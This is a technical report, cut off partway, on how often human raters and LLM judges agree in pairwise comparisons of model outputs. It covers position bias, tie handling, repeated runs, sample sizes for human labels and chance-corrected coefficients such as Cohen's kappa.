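# Agreement between human raters and LLM judges in pairwise comparisons, and how added information changes it

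## What it means for a person and a model to agree on the better answer

LLM-as-a-judge means using a large language model to grade what language models write. Much of this grading is pairwise comparison, in which the grader gets a request and two responses and picks the better one or, if the rules allow, declares a tie. People did this job before models did, and they still do it when there is money to pay them. So the obvious way to check a grading model is to give people the same pairs and count how often their verdicts match the model's.

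In this report, a rater is a person who compares or scores responses, and a judge is a language model that does the same. Other papers use these terms more loosely. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the name "LLM-as-a-judge", uses "judge" for both people and models. The agreement rate of two evaluators is the share of pairs on which they give the same verdict.

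### How a comparison runs

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a judge as a function, $\hat{y} = J(x, C)$, where $x$ is the thing being evaluated, $C$ is the accompanying context, and $\hat{y}$ is the verdict. In a pairwise comparison, $x$ is the two responses. $C$ contains the request and the grading instructions, and can also include information such as a correct answer or a note on who is asking. The same description roughly fits a human rater, except that a person also brings unwritten context.

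Zheng and colleagues used requests such as writing an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii. They instructed the LLM judge to be impartial, ignore length, and consider six qualities, including accuracy and creativity, but did not say how to weigh those qualities against each other. The judge had to write a short explanation, then give a code for the first response, the second, or a tie. Human raters saw nearly the same instructions above the two posts and clicked a button to answer. Neither the judge nor the raters knew who wanted the post or why.

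GPT-4 sometimes changed its verdict when the two responses swapped places, which matters for the figures below. The researchers therefore had it judge every pair in both orders and recorded a win only if the same response won both times.

### Why judges do work that raters used to do

People use models as judges mainly because of the cost of human judgment. For *GDPval*, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work in 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts from each occupation compare deliverables such as reports and slide decks without knowing who or what had made them. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Evaluating one model on 220 tasks, with three attempts per task and three experts per attempt, takes 1,980 comparisons, or about a working year of expert time. OpenAI also trained an automated grader, which is faster and cheaper, but the company still recommends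 using experts and does not consider the grader a full substitute.

People can compare chat responses much faster than slide decks, but the number of comparisons grows quickly there too. Six models make 15 pairings, so 80 questions require 1,200 comparisons even if only one person rates each pair. A developer who wants new results after each change to a model can't have a panel of people repeat the ratings every time.

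LLM judges have accordingly spread well beyond research papers. *Agent-as-a-Judge* describes their use in ranking models, supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning, and filtering machine-written training data. The survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) calls them the dominant way to evaluate many text-generation tasks, though mostly in English. A current commercial example is AA-Briefcase, a test of office work described in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. For each pairwise comparison of analysis or presentation, the firm draws one judge from three models: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

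### Who agrees with whom

"Agreement" can refer to three quantities. Human–human agreement compares two human raters and gives some idea of how much people can agree on the task. Judge–human agreement compares an LLM judge with a human rater, and is the figure people usually quote in a judge's favour. Judge–judge agreement compares two LLM judges. It is by far the cheapest to collect because it needs no human raters, but it is weak evidence of what people would say.

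LLM judges can agree with each other much more than they agree with people. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement on 2,430 pairs of answers to health questions in three Indian languages, using Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Judges reached 0.445 with each other and 0.128 with people. The judges may share blind spots because they learned from overlapping text in similar ways, and even high agreement among them can't rule that out. On a second dataset, the gap depended on what the evaluators were scoring. When the task had verifiable constraints, the correlation between judges' and raters' scores was 88% as high as the correlation between raters. On two more subjective criteria, it was 58% and 66% as high. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for grading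 against written criteria. Judges matched each other more than they matched the human labels, and their errors tended to coincide.

An agreement figure also means little unless readers know who the raters were, because a judge can agree with one group of people and not another. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) took 1,600 summaries that both a panel of three experts and a panel of five crowd workers had scored. One judge's scores correlated 0.43–0.61 with the experts' scores and 0.03–0.07 with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers weren't clicking at random, since their pooled scores were reliable. They were apparently responding to something in the summaries other than what the experts responded to.

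### The 2023 figures

The best-known agreement figures come from Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding. In one, the first turn asks for a post about Hawaii, and the second asks for a rewrite in which every sentence starts with the letter A. Six models answered the questions: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude-v1, Vicuna-13B, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B. The 58 human raters, mostly graduate students, earned $20 for every 20 questions and cast about 3,000 votes in total. The LLM judges compared all the pairs of answers.

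The study defines agreement as a probability. Draw a question at random, then draw one evaluator of each type at random, making sure that they are not the same individual. The agreement between the two types is the chance that the two evaluators give the same verdict. For the first turn the results were:

| Evaluators | Ties left out | Ties kept |
|---|---|---|
| Two raters | 81% | 63% |
| GPT-4 and a rater | 85% | 66% |
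| GPT-4 and Claude-v1 | 94% | 63% |
| Two random guessers | 50% | 33% |

The right-hand column also counts a judge's verdict as a tie if it flipped when the responses changed places.

Both columns describe the same votes, but the 85% counts only the 859 comparisons, out of 1,343, in which GPT-4 and the rater each named a winner. With ties included, the two disagree one time in three, though someone who sees only the 85% will think they disagree about one time in seven. The 94% agreement between GPT-4 and Claude-v1 is even less reliable, because leaving out ties removes more than half of their comparisons.

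The paper's main claim, that GPT-4 agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other, is a fair reading of either column. GPT-4's higher figure, 85% against 81%, does not show that it was the better evaluator. Zheng and colleagues note that their way of calculating human–human agreement may understate it, and *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) finds that scoring LLM judges against pooled human labels often makes them look equal or superior to people.

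The choice of models also explains some of the agreement. GPT-4 agreed with the raters on 70% of comparisons between closely matched models and nearly 100% when the pairing was lopsided, as many in the study were. LLaMA-13B, a base model without chat training, won 2% of its coding comparisons. Patwardhan and colleagues saw the same effect two years later, with agreement highest on the output of the least capable models. Their grader, built on GPT-5, agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time (by a measure that gives half credit when only one side calls a tie).

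The GPT-4 of 2023 and the six contestants have long been superseded, so 85% shouldn't be read as an estimate for a judge in use today. *MindTailor* (2026), a paper on emotional-support chatbots, still uses the human figures of 63% and 81% as its reference point, though its texts and evaluators are different. That seems like a mistake, or at least a shortcut, because human–human agreement varies. It was 99.8% in *MKA* (2026), where raters marked single criteria as pass or fail instead of choosing between responses.

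### Agreeing and being right

A gold label is a verdict known to be right by independent means, such as a unit test or an error the researchers planted. Accuracy is agreement with the gold label. Two evaluators can agree with each other often while rarely agreeing with the gold label.

In one transcript from Zheng and colleagues' appendix, GPT-4 compares two responses to a question asking how many integers satisfy |*x* + 5| < 10. One response gives 19 with no working. The other works through two cases and correctly finds that the integers run from −14 to 4, but counts 20 of them. There are 19 (fourteen negative numbers, zero, and four positive ones). GPT-4 was instructed to solve the problem independently before grading, but it reproduced the worked solution, including the miscount, and chose the response with 20. Given the question on its own, it answered 19. If a hurried rater also chose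 the response with the derivation, the two verdicts would count as agreement even though both were wrong.

How often might something like this happen? Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built pairs of long factual responses and planted errors in one response of each pair, so that the right verdict was never in doubt. Three raters, when they didn't call a tie, picked the right response 77% of the time. A judge running on GPT-4o managed 63% with a minimal prompt and 81% once it could check facts by web search. (A longer prompt without any search got it to 78%, so search doesn't deserve all the credit.)

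With ties excluded, there are only two possible verdicts, so the 81% judge and the 77% raters agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 0.81 × 0.77 + 0.19 × 0.23, or about 67% of pairs. If they never erred on the same pair, agreement would be 58%. If the judge erred only where the raters did, it would be 96%. The same two accuracies are therefore compatible with almost any agreement rate in a published paper. Worse, a judge that never erred would agree with these raters on only 77% of pairs, and a less accurate judge that made the same mistakes as the raters could easily agree with them more often.

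Agreement with suitable raters is still a direct measure of what readers prefer, which is what a developer wants to predict for something like a blog post about Hawaii, where no unit test exists. Even questions with a correct answer often leave room for preference. In *Correct Looks Better*, Remeli and Hardt (2026) ran judges on five benchmarks with known answers and found that in about 58% of comparisons both responses were right or both were wrong, so correctness couldn't decide between them. When they pooled the verdicts into a ranking of models, though, its rank correlation with the models' true accuracy was above 0.9 on four of the five benchmarks. A judge can evidently be unreliable on single pairs and still put models in roughly the right order. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether this also holds for open-ended requests.

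### What else an evaluator might know

Added information is anything that an evaluator sees beyond the request and the two responses. In the notation above, it is an enlargement of $C$. The main kinds, with who may receive them, are:

- A description of the user, such as their purpose or expertise, can go to raters and judges alike, and it should matter most for an underspecified query, meaning a request that leaves out what one needs to know to say which answer is better.
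- A reference answer, which the evaluator is to treat as correct, can also go to either; Zheng and colleagues offered raters a solution for some maths and reasoning questions and tested a judge prompt that contained one.
- A rubric or checklist sets out the criteria that a good response should meet, and researchers can give the same one to both sides, as in the validation of *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where six raters and a judge applied the same criteria.
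- Search results and the output of running code went only to the judge in Findeis and colleagues' experiments, though a rater can look things up or run a program too.
- Another evaluator's opinion or label can go to either side, and in the 2023 study raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning and had the option to change their vote.

Information given to only the judge or only the raters can raise or lower their agreement. In *RAVEL* (2026), a test of writing tasks, a high-quality reference answer did more than any other component of the judge's prompt to align its preferences with people's. Letting a judge look up facts can lower agreement, because when it catches an error that the raters missed, its correct verdict no longer matches theirs.

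## Collecting verdicts from raters and from the judge

Before collecting verdicts, anyone measuring agreement has to decide which pairs to use, who rates them, how to handle ties, how often to run the judge, and how many human labels to pay for. Some of these choices change the agreement figure more than switching to a better judge would.

### Which pairs

The easiest way to get a high agreement rate is to use easy pairs. In the 2023 data of Zheng and colleagues, agreement rose from 70% on the hardest pairs to nearly 100% on the easiest. A developer comparing this week's version of a model with last week's has hard pairs, with agreement near 70%, and an average over six models of very uneven quality is a poor guide to that case.

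Validating judges only on easy pairs can hide how much they differ. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran 21 judges on MT-Bench, the set of questions and human votes from the 2023 study, and on JudgeBench, a set of 350 harder items whose labels record which response is correct. On MT-Bench, leaving out pairs that people had called a tie, every judge matched the human label between 79% and 85% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 got 84.8%, and Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, got 84.1%. On JudgeBench, Opus got 95.6% and Llama got 66.4%.

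Difficulty is probably only part of the explanation. MT-Bench labels record preferences, and two raters agree on only about 81% of such pairs, so any judge has little room to score above 85%. Norman and colleagues recommend validating a judge on at least two sets, one with preference labels and one with correctness labels.

Removing easy pairs by keeping only those on which the raters disagreed biases the comparison in the judge's favor. If two raters judge every pair without ties, and only the pairs on which they gave opposite verdicts are kept, their agreement on those pairs is 0% by construction. The judge has to agree with one of them each time, so its average agreement with the two is 50%, even if it chooses at random. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* calls this double dipping, because the same ratings select the pairs and then supply the human baseline, while the judge's scores play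 no part in the selection. As a control, the study puts a human rater in the judge's place. If that person also seems to beat the panel, the selection produced the advantage. Using one group of raters to find the hard pairs and another to measure agreement on them would avoid the problem, but it would require more ratings.

Comparing only some of the pairs reduces the raters' work. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had six models answer 20 prompts, arranged the six answers to each prompt in a circle, and paired each answer with its two neighbours. This gave 120 pairs instead of the 300 in a full comparison, few enough for six people to rate every one.

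### Who rates them

Raters are usually crowd workers, experts or the users themselves. Zheng and colleagues used graduate students as raters for MT-Bench and users for Chatbot Arena, a website where a visitor asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better reply. On 3,000 Arena votes, GPT-4 agreed with the users 87% of the time when ties were excluded and 64% when they were included, almost the same as its 85% and 66% with the students. The questions and models also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the raters. Users have the advantage of knowing what they wanted, but only one person votes on each Arena conversation, so there is no rate of agreement between humans to compare with the 87%.

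On summaries, how well the judge agreed with human raters depended heavily on who the raters were. Narayanan's judge tracked the experts' scores but hardly tracked the crowd workers', and the gap remained with a judge 64 times larger. The three experts predicted the crowd's scores no better than the judge did. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured agreement in the same two panels with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Alpha among the experts was 0.40 for relevance and 0.80 for factual consistency, and among the crowd workers it was around 0.5 on every criterion. Between the two groups, it never rose above 0.25.

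Hiring experts isn't enough either. In the first round of expert scoring for that dataset, the experts agreed with each other less than the crowd workers did (0.41 against 0.49, on a related measure). The experts reached 0.71 only in a second round.

*A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 studies that used LLM judges on healthcare tasks. Thirteen involved no human experts, though one would expect them in medicine. The other 36 had a median of three experts, and only five studies had 20 or more. The largest panel was HealthBench's, with 262 physicians. Three experts may be enough to spot a wrong drug dose. But physicians often disagree about diagnostic reasoning, so a panel of three could easily lean one way by chance.

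A researcher can also get a flattering result by picking poor raters. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) presents a procedure for deciding whether a model may replace human raters, based on whether the model or a left-out rater is closer to the remaining raters. The paper's simulations show that a model might pass simply because the raters are weak and inconsistent. The paper recommends that researchers describe their raters in detail and publish the individual ratings, which seems like a minimum standard.

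Dropping raters afterwards causes a milder version of the same problem. The diffusion-model study left out one of its six raters, whose agreement with the other five was 0.49, compared with 0.56 among those five. This may well have been right, but excluding the rater who agrees least with the others automatically raises human–human agreement, so the exclusion rule should be set before anyone looks at the verdicts.

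### What to do about ties

An evaluator who sees no difference between two responses can declare a tie if the rules permit it; otherwise, they have to guess. Researchers who permit ties can keep them in the agreement calculation or drop every pair that has one. Suppose two raters look at 100 pairs, see a difference in 70 of them, and agree on 80% of those 70. The table shows their agreement rate under each rule, assuming that a rater who sees no difference and has to choose picks at random.

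| The other 30 pairs | Ties kept | Forced choice | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both raters see all 30 as equal | 86% | 71% | 80% |
| Each rater sees a different 15 as equal | 56% | 71% | 80% |

So keeping ties can push the figure well above or below the other two, depending on whether the raters call ties on the same pairs. Raters often call ties on different pairs. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, one rater called a tie and the other picked a side in 63% of the pairs they disagreed on, so most of the disagreement was over whether a difference was big enough to matter. When both picked a side, they agreed well, with kappas averaging 0.68.

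Dropping ties therefore removes the most contested pairs, and it can make a bad judge look decent. On the Arena votes, Claude-v1 agreed with users 84% of the time without ties, only three points below GPT-4. With ties included, Claude-v1 agreed 53% of the time and GPT-4 64%. Claude-v1 often changed its verdict when the responses swapped places, and each change counted as a tie, so fewer than half of its comparisons remained once ties were dropped.

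*ReFigBench* (2026), a test in which models rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, has the same issue with a recent judge. The judge scores each submission separately, and the higher score wins. People expressed a clear preference in 2,990 of 4,270 ratings, and the judge picked the same side in 72.4% of those. With ties as a third possible verdict, agreement falls to between 51% and 53%, depending on how close two scores must be to count as a tie. Raters agreed with each other 59.1% of the time, a figure that apparently covers every pair rated by more than one person, including ties. It is therefore fairer to compare that figure with the 51–53%, which puts the judge below the raters. The paper instead compares it with the 72.4% and notes that the judge comes out ahead.

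Studies that drop ties use different rules. Zheng and colleagues dropped a pair if either evaluator called it a tie. Norman and colleagues dropped a pair only if the human label was a tie, so a judge that called a tie when the human had picked a winner was marked wrong. The second rule is stricter on the judge and probably closer to what matters in use.

Raters may also vote for a tie when they are not indifferent. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations. A rater who would choose the first response under one interpretation and the second under another cannot record that with a single vote, and may call it a tie.

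### Which response comes first

LLM judges can favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure this, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and showed each pair of answers, which were nearly identical in quality, to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46% and Claude-v1 on 24%. GPT-4's inconsistent verdicts mostly favoured whichever response came first. Claude-v1's consistency rose to 56% when the researchers renamed the assistants, so the name "Assistant A" accounted for part of its inconsistency.

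Those results come from 2023 models on a deliberately hard test. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges in March and April 2026 and measured each one's flip rate, the share of pairs on which the verdict changes with the order. The median was 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. These were ordinary pairs, so the drop from GPT-4's 35% overstates the improvement. Judges also varied widely. GPT-4o-mini flipped on 38% of JudgeBench pairs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro flipped less often there than on the easier MT-Bench. The researchers switched off built-in reasoning in the models that have it, and a judge that reasons first might do better or worse.

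A flip rate doesn't show which position a judge favours. A judge that flips on many pairs can still have no overall preference, if half its flips favour the first response and half the second. Norman and colleagues measure the preference separately, as the distance between the first response's win rate and 50% when every pair appears in both orders. That distance was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B.

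The standard precaution against position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, as Zheng and colleagues did. Randomising the order and judging each pair once is cheaper. Over thousands of pairs, the bias cancels out of a model's win rate, but it remains in the individual verdicts, so randomising doesn't correct an agreement rate, which depends on getting each pair right. For human raters, randomising is usually the only affordable option, because showing someone the same pair twice doubles the cost, and they may remember their first verdict.

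Running each comparison in both orders doubles the cost, and some researchers skip it. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether judges prefer answers in English to answers in other languages, averaged both orders for all its judges except GPT-5.1, which was run in only one order on the cross-language comparisons because of the budget. Only three of the 49 healthcare studies tested for position bias, but only seven of the 49 used pairwise comparison.

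### Running the judge more than once

A judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt, because language models normally pick each word with some randomness. Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each on 761 MT-Bench comparisons, with the same prompt and settings every time. Qwen3-32B was the most consistent, but it gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the comparisons. Alpha across its runs was 0.56, and for Llama 3.1 70B it was 0.27, where 0.8 is the usual threshold for good agreement. Judges this inconsistent probably can't agree reliably with people.

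Turning off the randomness sounds like the natural fix, but it only makes the judge repeat one answer, right or wrong. On a separate task, spotting summaries that contradict their source, Haldar and Hockenmaier compared the options:

| Judge | Average single run | Randomness off | Majority of three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 59.1% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 69.3% | 72.3% |
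| Qwen 3 | 79.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |

The figures are accuracies against human labels, weighted so that both kinds of summary count equally. The paper describes the middle column as a loss in performance, but its differences from a single run are about as small as the variation between runs. The safer reading is that switching off the randomness gained nothing, while a majority vote gained 1 to 2.5 points and took three times the computation.

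Norman and colleagues found judges to be far more repeatable. With randomness set to its minimum, average test–retest reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench. They used different settings and different, mostly newer models, so the two papers don't contradict each other. A repeatable judge can still be a poor one, since a judge that always chose the first response would be perfectly repeatable. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, at 0.992, but it had the worst position bias and picked the correct response on 64.5% of JudgeBench items, where guessing would get about half.

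Interpreting the flip rate also requires repeat runs. If a judge's verdict changes on 8% of pairs when the prompt is unchanged, a 9% flip rate after swapping is mostly noise and gives almost no information about the effect of position. Three runs in each order take six calls per pair, which is practical for a validation set of a few hundred pairs even if it isn't for daily use.

Haldar and Hockenmaier point out that these benchmarks contain no repeat ratings from the same person, so the judges' self-agreement cannot be compared with that of human raters.

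### How many human labels

Evaluators commonly have experts rate a convenient sample, measure their agreement with the judge and, if agreement is high enough, use only the judge from then on. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes keeping human ratings in the final estimate. The judge scores every item, people score a random subsample, and the estimate combines the two sets of scores.

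Suppose the aim is to estimate how often people would prefer model A to model B across $N$ pairs. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if a rater prefers A on pair $i$ and 0 otherwise, let $X_i$ be the prediction of $Y_i$ based on the judge's verdict, and let $\pi$ be the chance that a pair goes to a rater. If $S$ is the set of pairs that people rated, Kim's estimator becomes

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in S} \frac{Y_i - X_i}{\pi}$$

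The first term is the estimate from the judge's verdicts alone. The second is a correction based on the pairs where both verdicts are available. If the judge's predictions favour A by ten points too much, the correction subtracts ten points on average. Because the researcher decides which pairs people see, $\pi$ is known exactly, and the estimate stays valid even if the judge is terrible, although such a judge doesn't save any human work.

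How much work a good one saves depends on the variance. Kim's approximation amounts to

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n^*} \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)}{N}\left(\frac{1}{\pi}-1\right)$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the human ratings, and $n^*$ is the number of human labels that would give the desired precision with no judge at all. $\rho^2$ is the squared correlation between the human ratings and the predictions from the judge, and $R^2$ is its estimate from earlier data. The first term on the right is the uncertainty that would remain if people rated all $N$ items. The second is the penalty for having them rate only some, and it shrinks as the judge gets better at predicting them. Writing $n = \pi N$ for the number of human labels and rearranging gives

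$$n = \frac{N}{1 + \dfrac{N/n^* - 1}{1-\rho^2}}$$

In Kim's example, the goal is to match the precision of 200 human labels, $R^2$ is 0.7, and the judge scores 2,000 items. Then $N/n^* - 1$ is 9, dividing by 0.3 gives 30, and 2,000 divided by 31 is about 65. With the judge's scores, about 65 human labels therefore give the same precision as 200 without them. Adding more judge scores soon helps little, because $n$ can never fall below $n^*(1-\rho^2)$, which is 60 here.

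An $R^2$ of 0.7 is high for a judge, though. For two-way verdicts that split evenly, the correlation equals twice the agreement rate minus one, so 0.7 requires agreement of about 92%. GPT-4's 85% agreement from 2023 would give an $R^2$ of 0.49 and require 107 labels. Narayanan's judge had a correlation of at most 0.61 with experts, which would require about 130 labels out of 200, and it would save almost no labels with the crowd workers as raters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) likewise found small savings in simulations of a closely related method. When $\rho^2$ was below about 0.2, each human label was worth less than 1.25 labels in an ordinary test, and the paper recommends aiming for 0.4 or more.

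The formula also needs $R^2$ before the main study begins, so it has to come from a pilot. If the pilot estimate is 0.7 but the true value is 0.4, the 65 labels are equivalent to about 106 instead of 200, and the study is much less precise than planned.

When the judge is good at some kinds of item and bad at others, Kim suggests sending people more of the items it is bad at. With 500 items at an $R^2$ of 0.8, 500 at 0.3 and the same target of 200, the design with the fewest human labels uses 94, with 33 on the first group and 61 on the second. One sampling rate for both groups would need about 101. The reduction is modest, and the largest Kim reports is 12.9%.

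So far, the goal has been to estimate the human ratings. Checking the judge's quality is a separate task that needs its own labels. With 100 randomly chosen pairs and an observed agreement of 80%, the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way, which is wider than the range across Norman's 21 judges on MT-Bench. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (2026) is more encouraging, as it found that a fairly small number of human labels was enough to tell judges apart. But it studied the evaluation of methods that estimate a model's uncertainty, and it calls it a gamble to apply validation results from one setting to another.

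If human labels are scarce, it may help to choose carefully which items people label. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) first collects synthetic labels, then sends people a subset on which the judge's reliability, measured against the synthetic labels, is the same as on the full set. This was better than random selection for deciding whether a judge was above a threshold for deployment. It presumably works less well if the synthetic labels make the same mistakes as the judge. *Vintage Code, Modern Judges* (Fandina, Amram and colleagues, 2025) developed a method for sparse labels because so few experts remain who can assess code in languages like COBOL.

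A dataset can have many ratings but very few pairs rated by more than one person. MT-Bench has about 2,400 comparisons, but only 761 have votes from two or more people. In *ReFigBench*, the 59.1% agreement between raters is based on 154 pairs, compared with 4,270 ratings for the judge, so it has a margin of error of roughly eight points. Measuring a human baseline requires assigning the same pairs to several people from the start, which means covering fewer pairs for the same money.

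## Turning verdicts into an agreement figure

The agreement rate counts matching verdicts but makes no allowance for luck. With two options to choose from, evaluators who pick at random still agree about half the time. Statisticians have therefore devised coefficients that subtract the agreement expected from luck, and most of them have the same form:

$$\frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement rate and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative for agreement below chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate $P_e$, and on some data they give very different values.

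### Cohen's kappa on 100 pairs

Cohen's kappa is for two evaluators who both gave a verdict on every pair. It estimates $P_e$ from how often each of them used each label. Suppose a rater and a judge compare model X with model Y on 100 requests, with no ties allowed:

| | Judge picks X | Judge picks Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater picks X | 45 | 8 | 53 |
| Rater picks Y | 12 | 35 | 47 |
| Total | 57 | 43 | 100 |

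They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 pairs. If their verdicts had nothing to do with each other, they would both pick X on 0.53 × 0.57, or 30.2% of pairs, and both pick Y on 0.47 × 0.43, or 20.2%. So $P_e$ is 0.504, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.504}{1 - 0.504} \approx 0.60$$

Now suppose X is a much stronger model. Both evaluators pick X on 75 pairs and Y on only 5, and they still disagree on the other 20, split 8 and 12 as before. Agreement is still 80%, but the rater now picks X 83 times and the judge 87 times, which raises $P_e$ to 0.83 × 0.87 + 0.17 × 0.13, or 0.744. Kappa falls to 0.056 / 0.256, or about 0.22.

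This is the "kappa paradox", which statisticians have discussed since 1990. Shankar and Bangdiwala (2014), in *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*, give two tables with 85% agreement, one with a kappa of 0.70 and the other with a kappa of 0.32. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the effect becomes noticeable once the more common label passes about 60% of verdicts. If agreement stays at 80% and both evaluators pick the more common label at the same rate, kappa is 0.58 when that label gets 60% of the verdicts, 0.52 at 70%, 0.38 at 80% and −0.11 at 90%.

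The low value is reasonable, though. A judge that always picked X without reading anything would agree with the rater in the second example on 83% of pairs, more than the actual judge did. The actual judge picked Y on only 5 of the 17 pairs where the rater preferred Y. Its 80% agreement comes almost entirely from identifying (or guessing) that X is the better model overall.

This kind of skew is common when models are compared. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to compare models' coding answers from the point of view of different users. The judges agreed with each other 78% of the time, but their kappa was only 0.39. With evenly split verdicts and few ties, 78% agreement would correspond to a kappa of about 0.56. For some users, one model won more than 90% of the comparisons, which probably explains much of the difference.

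### Labelling by model or by position

Unlike an ordinary classification label, a pairwise verdict can be recorded in two ways. If X came first, a verdict for X can go into the table as "X" or as "the first response". Kappa depends on which one researchers choose.

Take the skewed example again, and suppose a coin toss had decided which model came first on each pair. Of the 75 pairs on which both evaluators picked X, X would have come first on about half, and the same goes for the other three cells. If the labels are positions, the expected table is:

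| | Judge picks first | Judge picks second |
|---|---|---|
| Rater picks first | 40 | 10 |
| Rater picks second | 10 | 40 |

Each evaluator now uses each label half the time, $P_e$ is 0.50, and kappa is back to 0.60. Nobody has changed a single verdict.

With model labels, kappa discounts the agreement two evaluators would reach because both usually prefer X, and with position labels, it discounts the agreement they would reach because both favour the same position. The judge that always picks X has a kappa of 0 under model labels and 0.66 under position labels. Model labels are therefore better for testing whether a judge can recognise when the weaker model did better. Position labels are more natural when a dataset pools many different models, as MT-Bench does, but a high kappa can then come partly from pairings where one model is much stronger, as a high agreement rate can. A kappa for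 pairwise data is hard to interpret unless the paper states which labels it used.

Position labels also work only if the order of the responses is randomised. The standard loading code for RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,981 pairs with a preferred and a rejected response, puts the preferred response first every time, so the human label is always "first". A judge that picks the preferred response on 95% of pairs then has an observed agreement of 95% and a chance agreement of 1 × 0.95, which is also 95%, so its kappa is exactly 0. Norman and colleagues had predicted kappas of at most 0.05 on this benchmark for that reason. Once they randomised the order, their 21 judges had kappas between 0.616 and 0.898.

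### A gap that chance doesn't explain

In the same study, agreement rates on MT-Bench exceed kappa by 34 to 41 percentage points for every judge. Claude Opus 4.6, for instance, has 84.8% agreement but a kappa of 0.489. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to chance agreement, which they put at about one third because there are three labels (first, second and tie).

A kappa of 0.489 doesn't fit an agreement rate of 84.8%, which would give a kappa of 0.77 if $P_e$ is one third and 0.70 if it is one half. With a $P_e$ of one third, a kappa of 0.489 requires observed agreement of about 66%, the rate Zheng and colleagues found for GPT-4 with ties kept. The kappa probably includes human ties that the agreement rate leaves out. If so, more than half of the gap between the two figures comes from ties and the rest from the correction for chance. The advice to report kappa next to the agreement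 rate is still sound, but the two should cover the same pairs.

### Coefficients that skew doesn't lower

Some researchers avoid kappa when one label dominates. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits it because its validation sets are skewed by design, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa instead. On one set, annotators agreed on 49 of 50 items. If all 49 had the same label, kappa would be 0, which seems an absurd summary of 98% agreement.

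The first alternative is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK. For two options, it assumes that $P_e$ is 0.50, so it equals $2P_o - 1$ and contains no information beyond the agreement rate. Kappa also equals PABAK, on average, when positions are random and neither evaluator favours either position.

The second is Gwet's AC1. For two options, let $p$ be the average of the two evaluators' shares of verdicts for X. AC1 then uses

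$$P_e = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest when the labels are balanced and shrinks as one label takes over, the opposite of kappa's $P_e$. In the skewed example, $p$ is 0.85, $P_e$ is 0.255, and AC1 is 0.73. The table compares the coefficients under model labels, with the judge that always picks X in the last row:

| Verdicts | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced example | 80% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
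| Skewed example | 80% | 0.22 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Judge always picks X, rater picks X on 83 | 83% | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.80 |

PABAK and AC1 avoid the paradox, but they also give a respectable score to a judge that reads nothing. Shankar and Bangdiwala recommend Bangdiwala's B, which would give that judge 0.83. None of these is a safe replacement for kappa if the judge may just be following the overall favourite. All three are more defensible when the skew is uninteresting and the aim is to show that annotators applied a label consistently.

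### More than two evaluators

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to a panel. Suppose $n$ evaluators judge each pair, and $n_{ic}$ of them choose option $c$ on pair $i$. The agreement on that pair is the share of all possible pairings of evaluators that match:

$$P_i = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_c n_{ic}(n_{ic}-1)$$

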